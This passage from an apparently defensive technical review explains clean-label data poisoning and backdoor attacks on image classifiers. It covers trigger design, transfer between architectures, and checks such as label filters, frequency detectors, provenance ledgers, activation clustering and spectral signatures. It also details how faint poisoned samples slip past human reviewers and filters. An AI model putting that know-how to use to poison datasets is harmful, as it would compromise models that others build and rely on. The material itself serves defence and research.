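Why should a model respond to such faint patterns at all? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answered that many of the patterns really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

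E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over pictures. In other words, f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The feature is robust if it remains useful when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary pictures, but a small perturbation can reverse it. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because it uses whatever lowers the loss.

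Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building training sets whose labels looked wrong to a person. They changed each picture slightly until a standard model put it in another class, then labelled it as that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". In one version they chose the new class at random, and in the other they gave every picture of a given class the same wrong label. They then trained new models on these pictures and tested them on ordinary pictures with correct labels. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet.

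| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, one fixed new label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. With random labels, a picture's visible content is almost useless for predicting its label, so the model must have learned mainly from the faint changes. Ilyas and colleagues mention a check by Gabriel Goh, who found that traces of robust features could explain a small part of the accuracy.

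That explanation doesn't work for the fixed labels. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a model that learns what dogs look like will mislabel the dogs in the test set as cats. The score of 43.7% means that the model learned a good deal from the faint features, even though the visible ones also predicted the training labels. A clean-label attacker similarly needs a model to learn a faint pattern when the visible content is already enough to predict the label. The attacker's task is harder, though, because Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every picture, while a backdoor attacker may control only one in a hundred.

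Fowl and colleagues kept the original labels, so a dog perturbed towards "cat" was still labelled "dog". Models trained on such pictures did worse than guessing. They had learned the altered training pictures, classifying 99.99% of them correctly, but they recognised only 6.16% of the same pictures without the alterations. When the researchers perturbed each class towards one fixed other class, the models' mistakes followed the same pairs. For example, a model trained on dogs with faint cat features classified ordinary cats as dogs. Relabelling the altered pictures with the classes the original network assigned to them raised accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%.

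That recovery might also have happened because labels from a trained network pass on information about its decision boundaries, even if the pictures hold no useful features. Fowl and colleagues tested this by using the CIFAR-10 network's predictions to label a very different dataset, photographs of house numbers. A model trained on those photographs did not reach comparable accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the perturbed pictures must have contained useful information beyond the labels.

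Results on ImageNet fit the same account. Perturbing the training images in each class towards a fixed other class, by at most 4/255, cut accuracy from 66.56% to 3.57%. Perturbations chosen to raise the loss without a target class cut accuracy only to 45.07%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that these untargeted perturbations pushed images into relatively few classes, which made the faint features less useful for telling the labels apart, so the model did not learn them.

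Neither set of experiments planted a backdoor, and the damage that Fowl and colleagues caused disappeared once the training set included enough clean data. A model trained on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 scored 87.90%, and one trained on that fifth plus the altered remainder scored 88.23%. The clean cat pictures labelled "cat" probably outweighed the altered dog pictures that carried cat features. A secret trigger avoids this conflict because no clean picture pairs it with a different label.

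Altered pictures can also be effective when they are a small part of the dataset, if they make up most of one class. In a face recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered only the photographs of the users they wanted to protect, and accuracy on those users fell from 86% to 8%. A reviewer should therefore check what share of each class, as well as of the whole dataset, came from a single source.

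Not every adversarial example relies on useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one model but do not transfer to others, and that cannot be used to train a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of trained weights. A bug can help someone attack that one model, but it is little use to a poisoner, whose samples have to influence a model that does not exist yet. Poisoned samples can therefore rely on the same features as some adversarial examples, but not all of them.

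### Transfer between models

If two models trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, a perturbation computed on one should often work on the other. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the set with one fixed wrong label per class, in which all the perturbations came from a single network. When the architectures were instead trained in the ordinary way, that network's adversarial examples most often fooled those that had learned most from the set. This would be expected if the perturbations carried features that the networks share.

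Poisoned samples also transfer between models, though how well depends on the attack. Fowl and colleagues computed their changes on one architecture, then trained five architectures on the altered data. These models scored between 6% and 11%, compared with 92% to 95% when trained on clean data. The attack transferred almost completely, but it altered the whole training set.

When Souri and colleagues altered only 1% of the pictures, their backdoor transferred less well, and its success rate fell from 85% to about 30% on other architectures. Ensembles of surrogate models averaged 53.60% when they excluded the victim's architecture and 73.30% when they included it. These figures probably understate the benefit of an ensemble, because the researchers retrained only the single surrogate on the poisoned data.

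Transfer between two architectures can also work better in one direction than the other. Samples made on VGG11, an older design, succeeded 57.47% of the time on the newer ResNet-18, but samples made on ResNet-18 succeeded only 31.96% of the time on VGG11. A model's owner can't assume that an unusual or more modern architecture will protect it.

Two models can rely on the same features even if an attack transfers poorly between them. Gradient matching depends on how a particular network's parameters respond to a picture, and two networks can store the same feature in quite different parameters. That may be why the 2026 attack with physical objects, which also matched gradients, almost never worked on an architecture outside the attacker's set.

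Backdoors transfer better between architectures when the trigger is an adversarial perturbation. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested all sixteen pairings of four architectures on CIFAR-10, using one to compute the trigger and one as the victim model. With 1% of the training images altered, the attack succeeded 87% to 99% of the time, depending on the pairing. The altered images had false labels, which make any trigger easier to learn, but the victim also had less to learn because its features already responded to the perturbation.

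### Triggers that work before any poisoning

A faint trigger that works on pictures of every class fits the definition of a universal adversarial perturbation for the backdoored model, because it is one small change that makes the model misclassify most inputs. The definition doesn't specify where the weakness came from, which matters to anyone who wants to remove it. To find out, a researcher can add the trigger to pictures and test them on a model trained only on clean data.

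Zhao, Ma and colleagues, in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020), used a universal adversarial pattern as their trigger. They looked for a single pattern that would make a clean model put videos from all the other classes in the target class. They made correctly labelled videos of the target class harder to classify, as Turner and colleagues had done with pictures, and then added the pattern to them. On UCF-101, a collection of videos in 101 classes, the attack succeeded 82.2% of the time with 30% of the target class altered.

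Turner and colleagues' method, which uses an arbitrary trigger, succeeded only 1.1% of the time on videos with the same share of altered samples and the same trigger size. In the same series of tests, it succeeded 78.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 43.7% on CIFAR-100, which has more classes and fewer pictures per class. Zhao and colleagues conclude that arbitrary triggers work poorly with large inputs, many classes and few samples per class.

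The comparison is strong evidence that an adversarial trigger is easier to plant under these conditions. It is weaker evidence about faint triggers, since the trigger tested was a patch in one corner of the frame. It also doesn't separate the patch's existing effect on a clean model from the effect added by poisoning.

Huang and colleagues tested several triggers on CIFAR-10, altering and falsely labelling 1% of the training pictures for each one. They measured separately how often each trigger worked on a clean model and on the poisoned model.

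| Trigger | Success on a clean model | Success on the poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation towards the target class | 74.82% | 99.91% |
| Arbitrary patch | 0.52% | 99.87% |
| Adversarial perturbation away from the target class | 0.00% | 0.01% |

The adversarial perturbation and the patch worked equally well on their poisoned models, but poisoning created almost all of the weakness to the patch, while the adversarial perturbation already worked three times out of four before poisoning strengthened it. The perturbation that pointed away from the target class never became a working trigger, even with false labels. Evidence against the target class can help an attacker when a separate trigger is added on top of it, as in the method of Turner and colleagues, but here it had to serve as the trigger itself.

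Removing every poisoned sample from a dataset would disable the patch, but the adversarial trigger would still work most of the time because the weakness comes from the clean data. Readers can therefore tell how much the poisoned samples achieved only if a paper reports the trigger's success rate on a clean model as well as on the poisoned one.

The gap between the two kinds of trigger was wider when the altered pictures kept their correct labels. Huang and colleagues altered 10% of the training pictures, aiming to make the model put any picture into any class they chose. Adversarial triggers succeeded 92.22% of the time on CIFAR-10, and arbitrary patches 10.84%. On Tiny-ImageNet the rates were 24.01% and 0.83%. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, adversarial perturbations of 8/255 succeeded 75.52% of the time on a clean model. The clean-label attack allowed larger perturbations, so poisoning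 probably accounts for no more than about 17 points of the 92.22%.

Huang and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each picture, so their triggers are not strictly universal. They also compared heatmaps of the regions the models relied on. The heatmap for a clean picture in a clean model looked much like the one for its triggered version in a backdoored model. They take this to mean that both models use similar regions, but a few heatmaps compared by eye are weak evidence of what happens inside a model.

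### Hidden triggers and the changes that teach them

In a hidden-trigger attack, only the poisoned training pictures resemble adversarial examples, not the trigger. The pictures of Souri and colleagues are similar in how the attacker makes them, but the trigger is a plainly visible patch, like the stickers used in dirty-label attacks. Someone who recovered the faint perturbation from a training picture would still not have the trigger.

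Unlike adversarial examples, poisoned samples need not fool any model. After training, the backdoored model correctly classifies the altered cat pictures as cats. The samples of Turner and colleagues are adversarial examples for the attacker's own classifier before they enter the training set, but those of Zeng and colleagues are not, because their perturbation makes a surrogate model more confident of the correct label. A reviewer who ran a clean model over the dataset and inspected the pictures it misclassified might catch samples that were made hard to recognise, but would have no reason to inspect those of Zeng and colleagues.

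### Which directions let a small trigger work

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) worked out mathematically which triggers a model can learn with little loss of accuracy. They consider an attacker who takes a share ρ of the training data, adds the same vector η to each of those samples and relabels them as the target class. They count the attack as successful if, as the training set grows, the backdoored model's error on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks at least as fast as a clean model's error on clean inputs.

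The outcome depends on the share ρ, the length of η and how the clean data are spread along η. If the trigger moves samples into a region with no clean data, a flexible model can learn the attacker's label there and keep its correct answers everywhere else. If the region also contains clean samples, the two sets of labels conflict and the model has to get some wrong. The best trigger therefore points in the direction where clean data thin out fastest.

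For data that follow a bell curve, this is the direction of least variance. The trigger also has to be long enough. With n training samples, and the trigger in the best direction, there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that the attack

succeeds if ‖η‖² ≥ c₂ ln n, and fails if ‖η‖² ≤ c₁ ln n

The logarithm grows slowly, so a much larger dataset needs only a slightly longer trigger. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger in that direction works however small it is. Wang and colleagues argue that photographs come close to this case because they fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and that this explains why invisible triggers can succeed.

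They also simulated two classes of points in a plane, one centred at (−3, 0) and the other at (3, 0), with a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. They tried the trigger in five directions, and it worked best when it pointed vertically, at right angles to the line between the classes. The classes differ only in their horizontal position, so an ideal clean classifier would ignore a vertical shift, which means the best trigger in this simulation is not an adversarial perturbation.

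A small calculation shows how the two kinds of attack are related. Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two classes of normally distributed data, with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how the data vary. The best classifier labels a sample x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the features vary independently, it weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance.

Suppose one feature has class means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a second has class means of +0.05 and −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Their weights are 1/1² = 1 and 0.05/0.02² = 125. A typical member of the positive class scores 1 × 1 + 125 × 0.05 = 7.25. Lowering the second feature by 0.1, a tenth of the first feature's standard deviation, changes the score to −5.25, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. The second feature is non-robust, and the altered sample is an adversarial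 example.

Now suppose that the two classes have the same mean on the second feature. A clean model then gives the feature zero weight, so an adversarial example cannot exploit it, even though a shift of 0.1 is still five standard deviations. A poisoner can still use the feature by adding training samples in which the shift occurs with the target label. Both attacks benefit from directions in which clean data hardly vary, but an adversarial example also needs the clean classes to differ in that direction, whereas poisoned samples create the difference that a backdoor needs.

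The evidence from real pictures is more limited than the theory. Wang and colleagues examined four existing attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that three of them changed the pictures relatively more in low-variance directions than a plain patch did. They also found that raising a patch's pixel value from 15 to 30 increased its success rate from 87% to 99%.

Wang and colleagues assume one constant trigger and false labels in their proofs, so their results don't cover hidden triggers or clean-label attacks. They also assume that the poisoned share of the dataset stays the same as the dataset grows. They leave open the question of when an attack can succeed if that share shrinks toward zero, which is the situation of an attacker who controls a few dozen pictures among tens of thousands.

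### A strong trigger made without a model

The fixed pattern in the 2026 preprint by Yang and colleagues also exploits directions in which photographs vary little. On CIFAR-10, it needed only 20 correctly labelled pictures and no surrogate model.

The attack therefore resembles adversarial examples in neither method nor material. Nobody used a model to search for the pattern. Yang and colleagues fixed it before looking at any class, so it cannot encode what distinguishes cats from dogs, and there is no reason to expect it to push a clean model towards whichever class the attacker later selects. In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, the pattern is not designed as a useful feature of the clean data, but it becomes useful when the poisoned samples tie it to a label.

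The altered samples still resemble adversarial examples when the model is used, because a small fixed change sends most pictures to the wrong class. But any faint trigger that works on many classes has this effect in a backdoored model, however the attacker found it.

The result comes from a single preprint by the attack's inventors, who tested it on four datasets and more than one family of architectures. If the result holds up, effective clean-label attacks often resemble adversarial examples but don't have to. Non-robust features help an attacker because a model already responds to them, but a distinctive, constant pattern can evidently work without that help.

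## Checking samples before training, and why the altered ones pass

A poisoned sample has no effect on the model if someone removes it before training, so an attacker has to design it to pass inspection as well as to plant a backdoor. These aims conflict, because the changes that teach a trigger best are often the easiest to notice. The attacker also usually can't know which checks the data will go through. Turner and colleagues could not be sure of evading every filter, so they accepted that one might flag some of their samples and concentrated on making those look plausible to the person who examines them next, rather than on beating any particular filter.

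Souri and colleagues point out that an attacker may not control how the victim labels the data, which is another reason to use samples whose labels are correct. The trigger added to inputs when the model is in use can be more conspicuous than the poisoned samples. Zeng and colleagues argue in *NARCISSUS* that these inputs get less scrutiny than training data because they arrive online and need an immediate answer.

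A check that finds only some of the poisoned samples may not stop the attack. In tests by Souri and colleagues, the attack succeeded 85% of the time with 500 altered pictures and about 50% of the time with 100. If a filter removed 400 of the 500, and the remaining 100 worked as well as the set of 100 in those tests, the attack would still succeed about half the time.

### Label agreement

One simple check compares each label with the opinion of a separate classifier. Turner and colleagues tried this on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, after turning 100 of them into dirty-label poisons. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures and used it to estimate how probable each training label was. Then they looked through the 300 pictures with the least probable labels and found more than 20 of the poisons. A random selection of 300 would contain, on average,

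300 × 100/50,000 = 0.6

poisons, so the ranking made the search more than thirty times as productive. Most of the 300 pictures were still clean. The reviewer could pick out the poisons among them because their labels were plainly wrong, such as "bird" on a picture of a ship.

This filter is better at detecting an attack than at cleaning the data. Nearly 80 of the 100 poisons were outside the 300 pictures reviewed, and Turner and colleagues had found that 75 dirty-label poisons were enough to create a very effective backdoor. But finding twenty plainly mislabelled pictures would give the owner good reason to investigate the rest.

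If the poisons are altered pictures of cats labelled "cat", the filter may still flag them when they are made as Turner and colleagues make theirs, to be hard to classify. The researchers stress that their samples can show up as outliers but will not look mislabelled. A reviewer who opens one will see a slightly odd picture of a cat. Standard datasets contain plenty of poor pictures, so this is not evidence of tampering, and the reviewer will probably put the picture back.

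A stricter owner could delete every flagged picture without looking at it. This would remove only 300 of the 50,000 pictures, but they would include unusual yet genuine ones that the model may need to learn from. Deletion would also miss samples like those in *NARCISSUS*, which are designed to make a classifier more confident of the correct label.

Label checks remain valuable against attackers who change labels, including those who change nothing else. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack called FLIP, which leaves every picture untouched and gives false labels to 3% of CIFAR-10. One of their checks finds the k pictures most similar to picture i and computes the share with a different label:

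d(i) = (1/k) × (number of the k nearest neighbours whose label differs from that of i)

A dog labelled "cat" should have mostly dogs as neighbours and therefore a high score. How well this works depends on the model used to measure similarity. Dey and Islam report the probability that a mislabelled picture scores higher than a correctly labelled one, where 0.5 is chance. The probability was 0.546 with representations from a model trained on the false labels, because that model had learned to fit them. It was 0.967 with representations from a public image model that was not trained on those labels.

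Good detection did not guarantee a safe model. Dey and Islam deleted suspicious pictures and retrained the classifier for four pairs of classes. With their best check, this removed the backdoor for one pair, but about a quarter of the attack's success remained for the other three.

These results don't carry over to clean-label attacks. A faintly altered cat image should have other cats as its neighbours, so its label will agree with theirs. Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger samples may be an exception, because the attacker makes their representations in a known public network match those of patched dogs. A reviewer using the same network might find dogs among a sample's neighbours, but the picture would still show a correctly labelled cat. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, recommends label checks for dirty-label attacks and describes clean-label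 samples as far harder to detect.

### Human review

People can notice a pasted patch, a wrong label or a badly distorted picture, but they become much less reliable as the changes get fainter. *WaNet* (2021) introduced a trigger that slightly warps the picture. In its test, 40 people each judged whether 50 pictures of traffic signs were genuine. Half of the pictures carried a trigger, and the participants had learned beforehand how the attack worked. They were wrong 28% of the time for the warped trigger, four times the highest rate for earlier triggers.

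The participants accepted 38.6% of the warped pictures as genuine, so they caught most of them. But their overall error rate was 28% on equal numbers of warped and clean pictures, which implies that they also rejected about 17% of the clean ones. At that rate, a reviewer would wrongly reject about 8,700 pictures in a clean dataset of 50,000. A few poisoned pictures would be hard to find among so many false alarms.

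Later attacks are even harder for reviewers to see. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 participants who knew what backdoor triggers typically look like tried to pick the one poisoned picture from each group of five. They did no better than guessing, which would be wrong 80% of the time. Ordinary review is harder still, because reviewers aren't told how many pictures are poisoned.

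Both tests come from the inventors of the attacks, who had an interest in showing that people missed them. But *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), a paper on defence from the group that developed *NARCISSUS*, found a similar pattern. It compared how well people and automated methods selected clean pictures from a poisoned dataset. When the attacker had changed the labels, people did far better than the automated methods, though they still missed many poisons. When the attacker had changed only the pictures, people did little better than chance and worse than most of the automated methods.

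A reviewer also sees the altered picture without the original to compare it with. Attack papers often print the two side by side, but in a dataset, a slightly grainy photo of a cat could have been altered or just taken with a cheap camera.

### Pixel and frequency statistics

A program can detect differences too faint for a person to notice, but only if it measures the right property. Changing each pixel by a few levels has little effect on pixel statistics such as a picture's average brightness or its distance from the average picture of its class, compared with how much genuine photographs of cats, for example, already vary. The alteration is large only along one direction in the space of pictures, and the defender doesn't know which.

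In *META-SIFT*, Zeng and colleagues tested whether distance from the class average could be used to select clean pictures. When the attacker had changed labels, 92% of the selected pictures were clean, compared with 83.3% for a random selection. For the *NARCISSUS* attack, both figures were 90%, so measuring distance did not help. They also tried replacing the average with a typical picture of the class, reconstructed from a model trained on the poisoned data. Every picture this method selected as clean was poisoned. That makes sense if the trigger acts as a strong feature of its class, since the pictures containing it would then look the most typical.

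Frequency statistics measure how a picture's brightness varies from place to place. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as a sky that gets lighter towards the horizon, and high frequencies describe sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. If every pixel in a row of clear sky has a brightness of 200, alternately adding and subtracting 8 along the row leaves the average at 200. But neighbouring pixels now differ by 16, which shows up clearly in the high frequencies.

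*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) reported that many existing triggers leave strong high-frequency traces that natural pictures lack. A detector based on these traces found 98.50% of triggered pictures on average, without advance information about which attack was used. The paper also presented triggers designed to avoid detection.

In tests by Zeng and colleagues, the frequency detector caught the original *NARCISSUS* trigger 100% of the time and a modified version 58.96% of the time. A frequency check is therefore worth running, but a clean result does not rule out a faint trigger.

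The detector also flags some clean pictures. Zeng and colleagues give its overall accuracy as 98.34% for the original trigger and 77.83% for the modified one. If half of the test pictures were clean, both figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.3% of the clean ones. In a training set of 50,000 pictures with 25 poisons, that would be about 1,650 false alarms. An owner who could spare that much data might delete everything flagged, which would remove all 25 poisons with the original trigger but leave about 10 with the modified one.

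### Duplicate search

Dataset builders search for duplicates mainly because repeated samples can distort training. An exact search compares files by their cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, so an exact search will not match an altered photograph to its original. A near-duplicate search looks for similar content, so it should still match the two if the perturbation is faint.

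The near-duplicate search can find an attacker's altered copy of a well-known public picture if the original is also in the dataset or in a reference collection. The reviewer can then subtract one picture from the other to see the perturbation. But many pipelines keep one copy and discard the rest, which destroys this evidence and may leave the altered copy in the dataset. Comparing the copies first is safer, though many harmless pairs will also differ because of resizing or compression.

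If an attacker alters unpublished photographs, the defender has no published originals to compare them with. Searching for similar pictures doesn't help either, because the poisoned samples can show very different cats. Even if they all contain the same faint pattern, nearly all of what the search compares is the cats and backgrounds. Searching for a repeated visible patch works only if the attacker left one in the training data.

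### What concealment costs the attacker

Making poisoned samples harder to notice usually weakens the backdoor or requires more poisoned samples. These CIFAR-10 results show this tradeoff for three attacks.

| Attack | Easier to detect | Harder to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Souri and colleagues, 500 altered pictures | 85.27% success with changes up to 16/255 | 37.32% success with changes up to 8/255 |
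| Turner and colleagues | 75 pictures with a fully visible trigger, over 50% success for half the classes | About 300 pictures needed with a faint trigger |
| Zeng and colleagues (*NARCISSUS*) | 97.36% success with 25 pictures, all detectable by frequency | 90.30% success with 400 pictures, 58.96% detectable by frequency |

A smaller perturbation bound doesn't weaken every attack equally. With only 25 altered pictures, the original *NARCISSUS* attack still succeeded 30.6% of the time at 2/255, an eighth of the usual bound, so even a bound that small doesn't stop every attack.

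The modified *NARCISSUS* trigger also reduced accuracy more than the original did. The model scored 93.16% on clean pictures, compared with 95.59% for a model trained on clean data. Zeng and colleagues reported the modified trigger's success rate with sixteen times as many poisoned pictures as the original, so the two rates don't show how the triggers would compare with the same number of poisoned pictures.

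A check can be useful even if a determined attacker can get past it, because it may force the attacker to submit more samples. Four hundred pictures are 8% of a CIFAR-10 class, and an owner who knows where each picture came from can notice that one person supplied that many, however ordinary they look.

### Records of origin, hashes and limits on contributors

The most detailed official advice on such records is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends recording where data came from and every later change in a cryptographically signed ledger, to which people can add new entries but can't alter old ones unnoticed. If someone permanently resizes or crops a picture, the result should go in as a new entry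 with the change documented.

These records make the other checks more effective. In the label-filter example, the reviewer found more than 20 of 100 dirty-label poisons. If the ledger showed they all came from one account, the owner could remove everything from that account, including the poisons the filter had missed. Without the ledger, the owner would know that someone had tampered with the data but not which other samples to distrust.

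Hashes protect data between collection and training. The agencies advise whoever compiles a dataset to attach a hash to each raw item, and whoever downloads it to compute the hash again and discard any item that doesn't match. This catches a picture that someone swapped in behind a web link after the dataset's list of links was published. The agencies also recommend checking the database's certificate before each training run, and stopping the run for a full audit if the check fails.

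A hash can show that a picture hasn't changed since the hash was computed, but not that the picture was harmless when it arrived. If a contributor alters a photograph before uploading it, the altered version will pass the check. Signed information about a picture's origin and editing history can help a reviewer decide whether to trust the source, but it can't establish that the content is safe either.

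The NSA and its partners note, in discussing edits to crowd-sourced websites, that subtle changes which look valid to human reviewers but affect machines are harder to defend against. They recommend anomaly detection before training but give no test results for it. The experiments described above suggest that it will work much better on wrong labels and crude triggers than on faint, correctly labelled alterations. The agencies call filtering a best-effort task for large models trained on web data, and say prescribing precise methods is not yet practical.

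The agencies set no explicit limit on how much of a dataset one contributor may supply. Their closest recommendation concerns data gathered by web crawlers, where a developer could accept a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker would then need to control many sites, but the rule would also exclude most original photographs, which may appear in only one place.

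A direct limit on how many pictures each contributor can supply would stop some attacks but not others. Suppose the limit were 25 of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10. Gradient matching rarely works with that few, but *NARCISSUS* and the fixed pattern of Yang and colleagues can still succeed more than 95% of the time. The limit would also have to apply to people rather than accounts, since an attacker can open several accounts.

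A strict limit is impossible for some datasets. In face recognition, each user may be the only source of pictures for their class, and a few altered photographs can be enough to plant a backdoor. The owner could collect some photographs of each user under supervision instead of relying entirely on uploads.

### A trusted subset

Several checks need some data that the owner trusts. The label filter of Turner and colleagues used 1,024 trusted pictures, and the frequency detector in *META-SIFT* used 100. Even slight contamination of the trusted data may make a check fail. When all 100 pictures were clean, the frequency detector caught 99.95% of samples poisoned by the method of Gu and colleagues. When Zeng and colleagues put one poisoned picture among the 100, the detector caught 3.11%, compared with the 50% expected from random deletion.

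The owner therefore shouldn't just draw a random sample from the untrusted data and look it over. If a share r of the dataset is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of m pictures contains at least one poison is approximately

1 − (1 − r)^m

If 1% of the data is poisoned, a random sample of 100 examples has a 63% chance of containing at least one poisoned example. If 0.05% is poisoned, the chance is 5% for a sample of 100 and 40% for a sample of 1,024. Human review would lower these risks if the poisoned examples were wrongly labeled, but hardly at all if they were only faintly altered.

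When the entire dataset comes from untrusted sources, *META-SIFT* may help by selecting clean samples automatically. It divides the data into two parts so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Poisoning changes the relation between pictures and labels, so a model trained on clean data should do poorly on the poisoned part. Zeng and colleagues report that the pictures META-SIFT selected were all clean under a wide range of attacks known by 2022. The method depends on poisoned data differing enough from clean data for the split to separate them.

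An independently collected subset does not depend on that assumption. The company in the cat-and-dog example could photograph a few hundred animals itself, record the hashes immediately and keep the files where contributors cannot change them. The pictures would need to resemble the uploads in subject and quality, or the company might mistake ordinary differences between cameras for tampering.

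## Screening a dataset with a model's internal representations

Most of the checks described so far examine pictures before anyone trains a model on them. An owner can learn more by training a model on the suspect data and looking at how it represents each picture. The model may well learn the backdoor, and the inspection depends on this, because a model that has learned a trigger may represent the pictures containing it differently from the rest. The backdoor does no harm if the owner uses the model only for inspection and then discards it.

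A calculation shows why pixels alone are not enough. Take again the picture with 3,072 values, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Each value's variance is 0.0625, and the variances add up to 192. Suppose a quarter of this total, 48, lies along one natural direction, such as overall brightness. An attacker now adds the ±8/255 pattern, a shift of 1.74, to 1% of the pictures in a class. Moving a share q of the pictures by a distance d adds a variance of

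q(1 − q)d² = 0.01 × 0.99 × 1.74² ≈ 0.03

along the direction of the shift. A program that searches the pixels for the direction of greatest variance will find brightness, which varies 1,600 times as much.

A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs learns to ignore much of the variation in brightness, which does little to distinguish them. Amplifying a trigger, however, helps the classifier fit the training data, because the trigger predicts the label in every training picture that contains it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argued in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that this should make poisoned pictures stand out in the representation. When they ran their detector directly on the pixels, the signal was too weak to find.

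### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed a detector that needs no trusted data. It has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. Run every training sample through it and record the activations of its last hidden layer.
3. Group the samples by label and compress each sample's activations to about ten numbers.
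4. Divide each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres so that the samples lie as close as possible to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is hard because k-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to judge them. The simplest is to compare their sizes. Clean classes split roughly in half, or 70 to 30 at worst, while classes with 15% poison split 85 to 15. They also tried the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. Clean classes scored up to 0.11 and most poisoned classes scored higher, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10.

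The most reliable way to tell whether a cluster was poisoned was to retrain the model without it, then use the retrained model to classify its pictures. If the model gives most of them their existing labels, the cluster is probably clean. If it assigns more of them to some other class, the cluster is probably poisoned, and its pictures came from that class.

On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean pictures with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels the same way gave 58.6%. On street signs, with 15% or 33% of a class poisoned, the method made no mistakes.

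All of these poisons had false labels, and Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on that. A stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign still looks like a stop sign. The model must still tell the two kinds of sign apart, so its representation of the poisoned picture stays close to those of other stop signs. An altered picture of a cat labelled "cat" has no other class to stay close to. The retraining test also stops being useful, at least for samples like those of *NARCISSUS*, because a model trained without them should still recognise them as cats, which matches their label.

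Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way to evade their method. They expected that an attacker who made the poisoned samples resemble the target class would also have to add adversarial perturbations to the test inputs, and so could not use a convenient trigger like a Post-it note. The following year, Saha and colleagues published a hidden-trigger attack that used correctly labelled poisoned samples and still used a patch as the trigger.

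### Spectral signatures

The method of Tran and colleagues starts in the same way, by training a classifier and grouping the representations by label. For each class, it then finds the direction v along which the representations vary most. In mathematical terms, v is the top singular vector of a matrix whose rows are the representations minus their average. Each picture gets an outlier score,

score(i) = ( (R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v )²

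where R(xᵢ) is the representation of picture i and R̄ is the class average. The score is high if the picture lies far from the average along v, on either side. The owner removes the pictures with the highest scores and trains a new model from scratch on the rest.

The owner has to assume an upper bound on the number of poisons in a class. The rule then removes one and a half times that number of pictures from every class, since the owner doesn't know which class is the target. On CIFAR-10, a bound of 500 means removing 750 of the 5,000 pictures in each class, or 7,500 in all, even if the dataset is clean.

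Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method works. Let q be the poisoned share of the class, Δ the difference between the average poisoned and average clean representations, and σ² a bound on how much either group varies along any direction. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/q

then some threshold along v separates the two groups, with less than a share q of either on the wrong side. In the pixel example, σ² is at least 48 and q is 0.01, so the two averages would have to be about 170 apart. The attacker's shift is 1.74.

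The gap was large enough in the representations of a trained network. Tran and colleagues planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 by putting a small mark, such as a single coloured pixel, on pictures from one class and adding them to another class under a false label. When they added poisoned cars to the cats, the largest singular value for the cat class rose from 1,017 to 1,884. In their main experiments with 500 poisoned pictures, the filter left at most seven in the dataset, and the retrained model misclassified marked pictures about as rarely as a clean model did. With 250 poisoned pictures, the filter left 57 in one case, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2%.

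The researchers also merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to test whether more natural variation would hide the poisons. The filter still removed every poisoned car from the merged class.

### The same filters on a hidden-trigger attack

In 2021, Souri and colleagues tested both filters on their own attack, which changed 500 pictures by up to 16/255. They removed whatever each filter flagged and trained a second network from scratch.

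| Filter | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.27% | 92.16% |
| Spectral signatures | 37.17% | 89.94% |
| Activation clustering | 15.17% | 72.38% |

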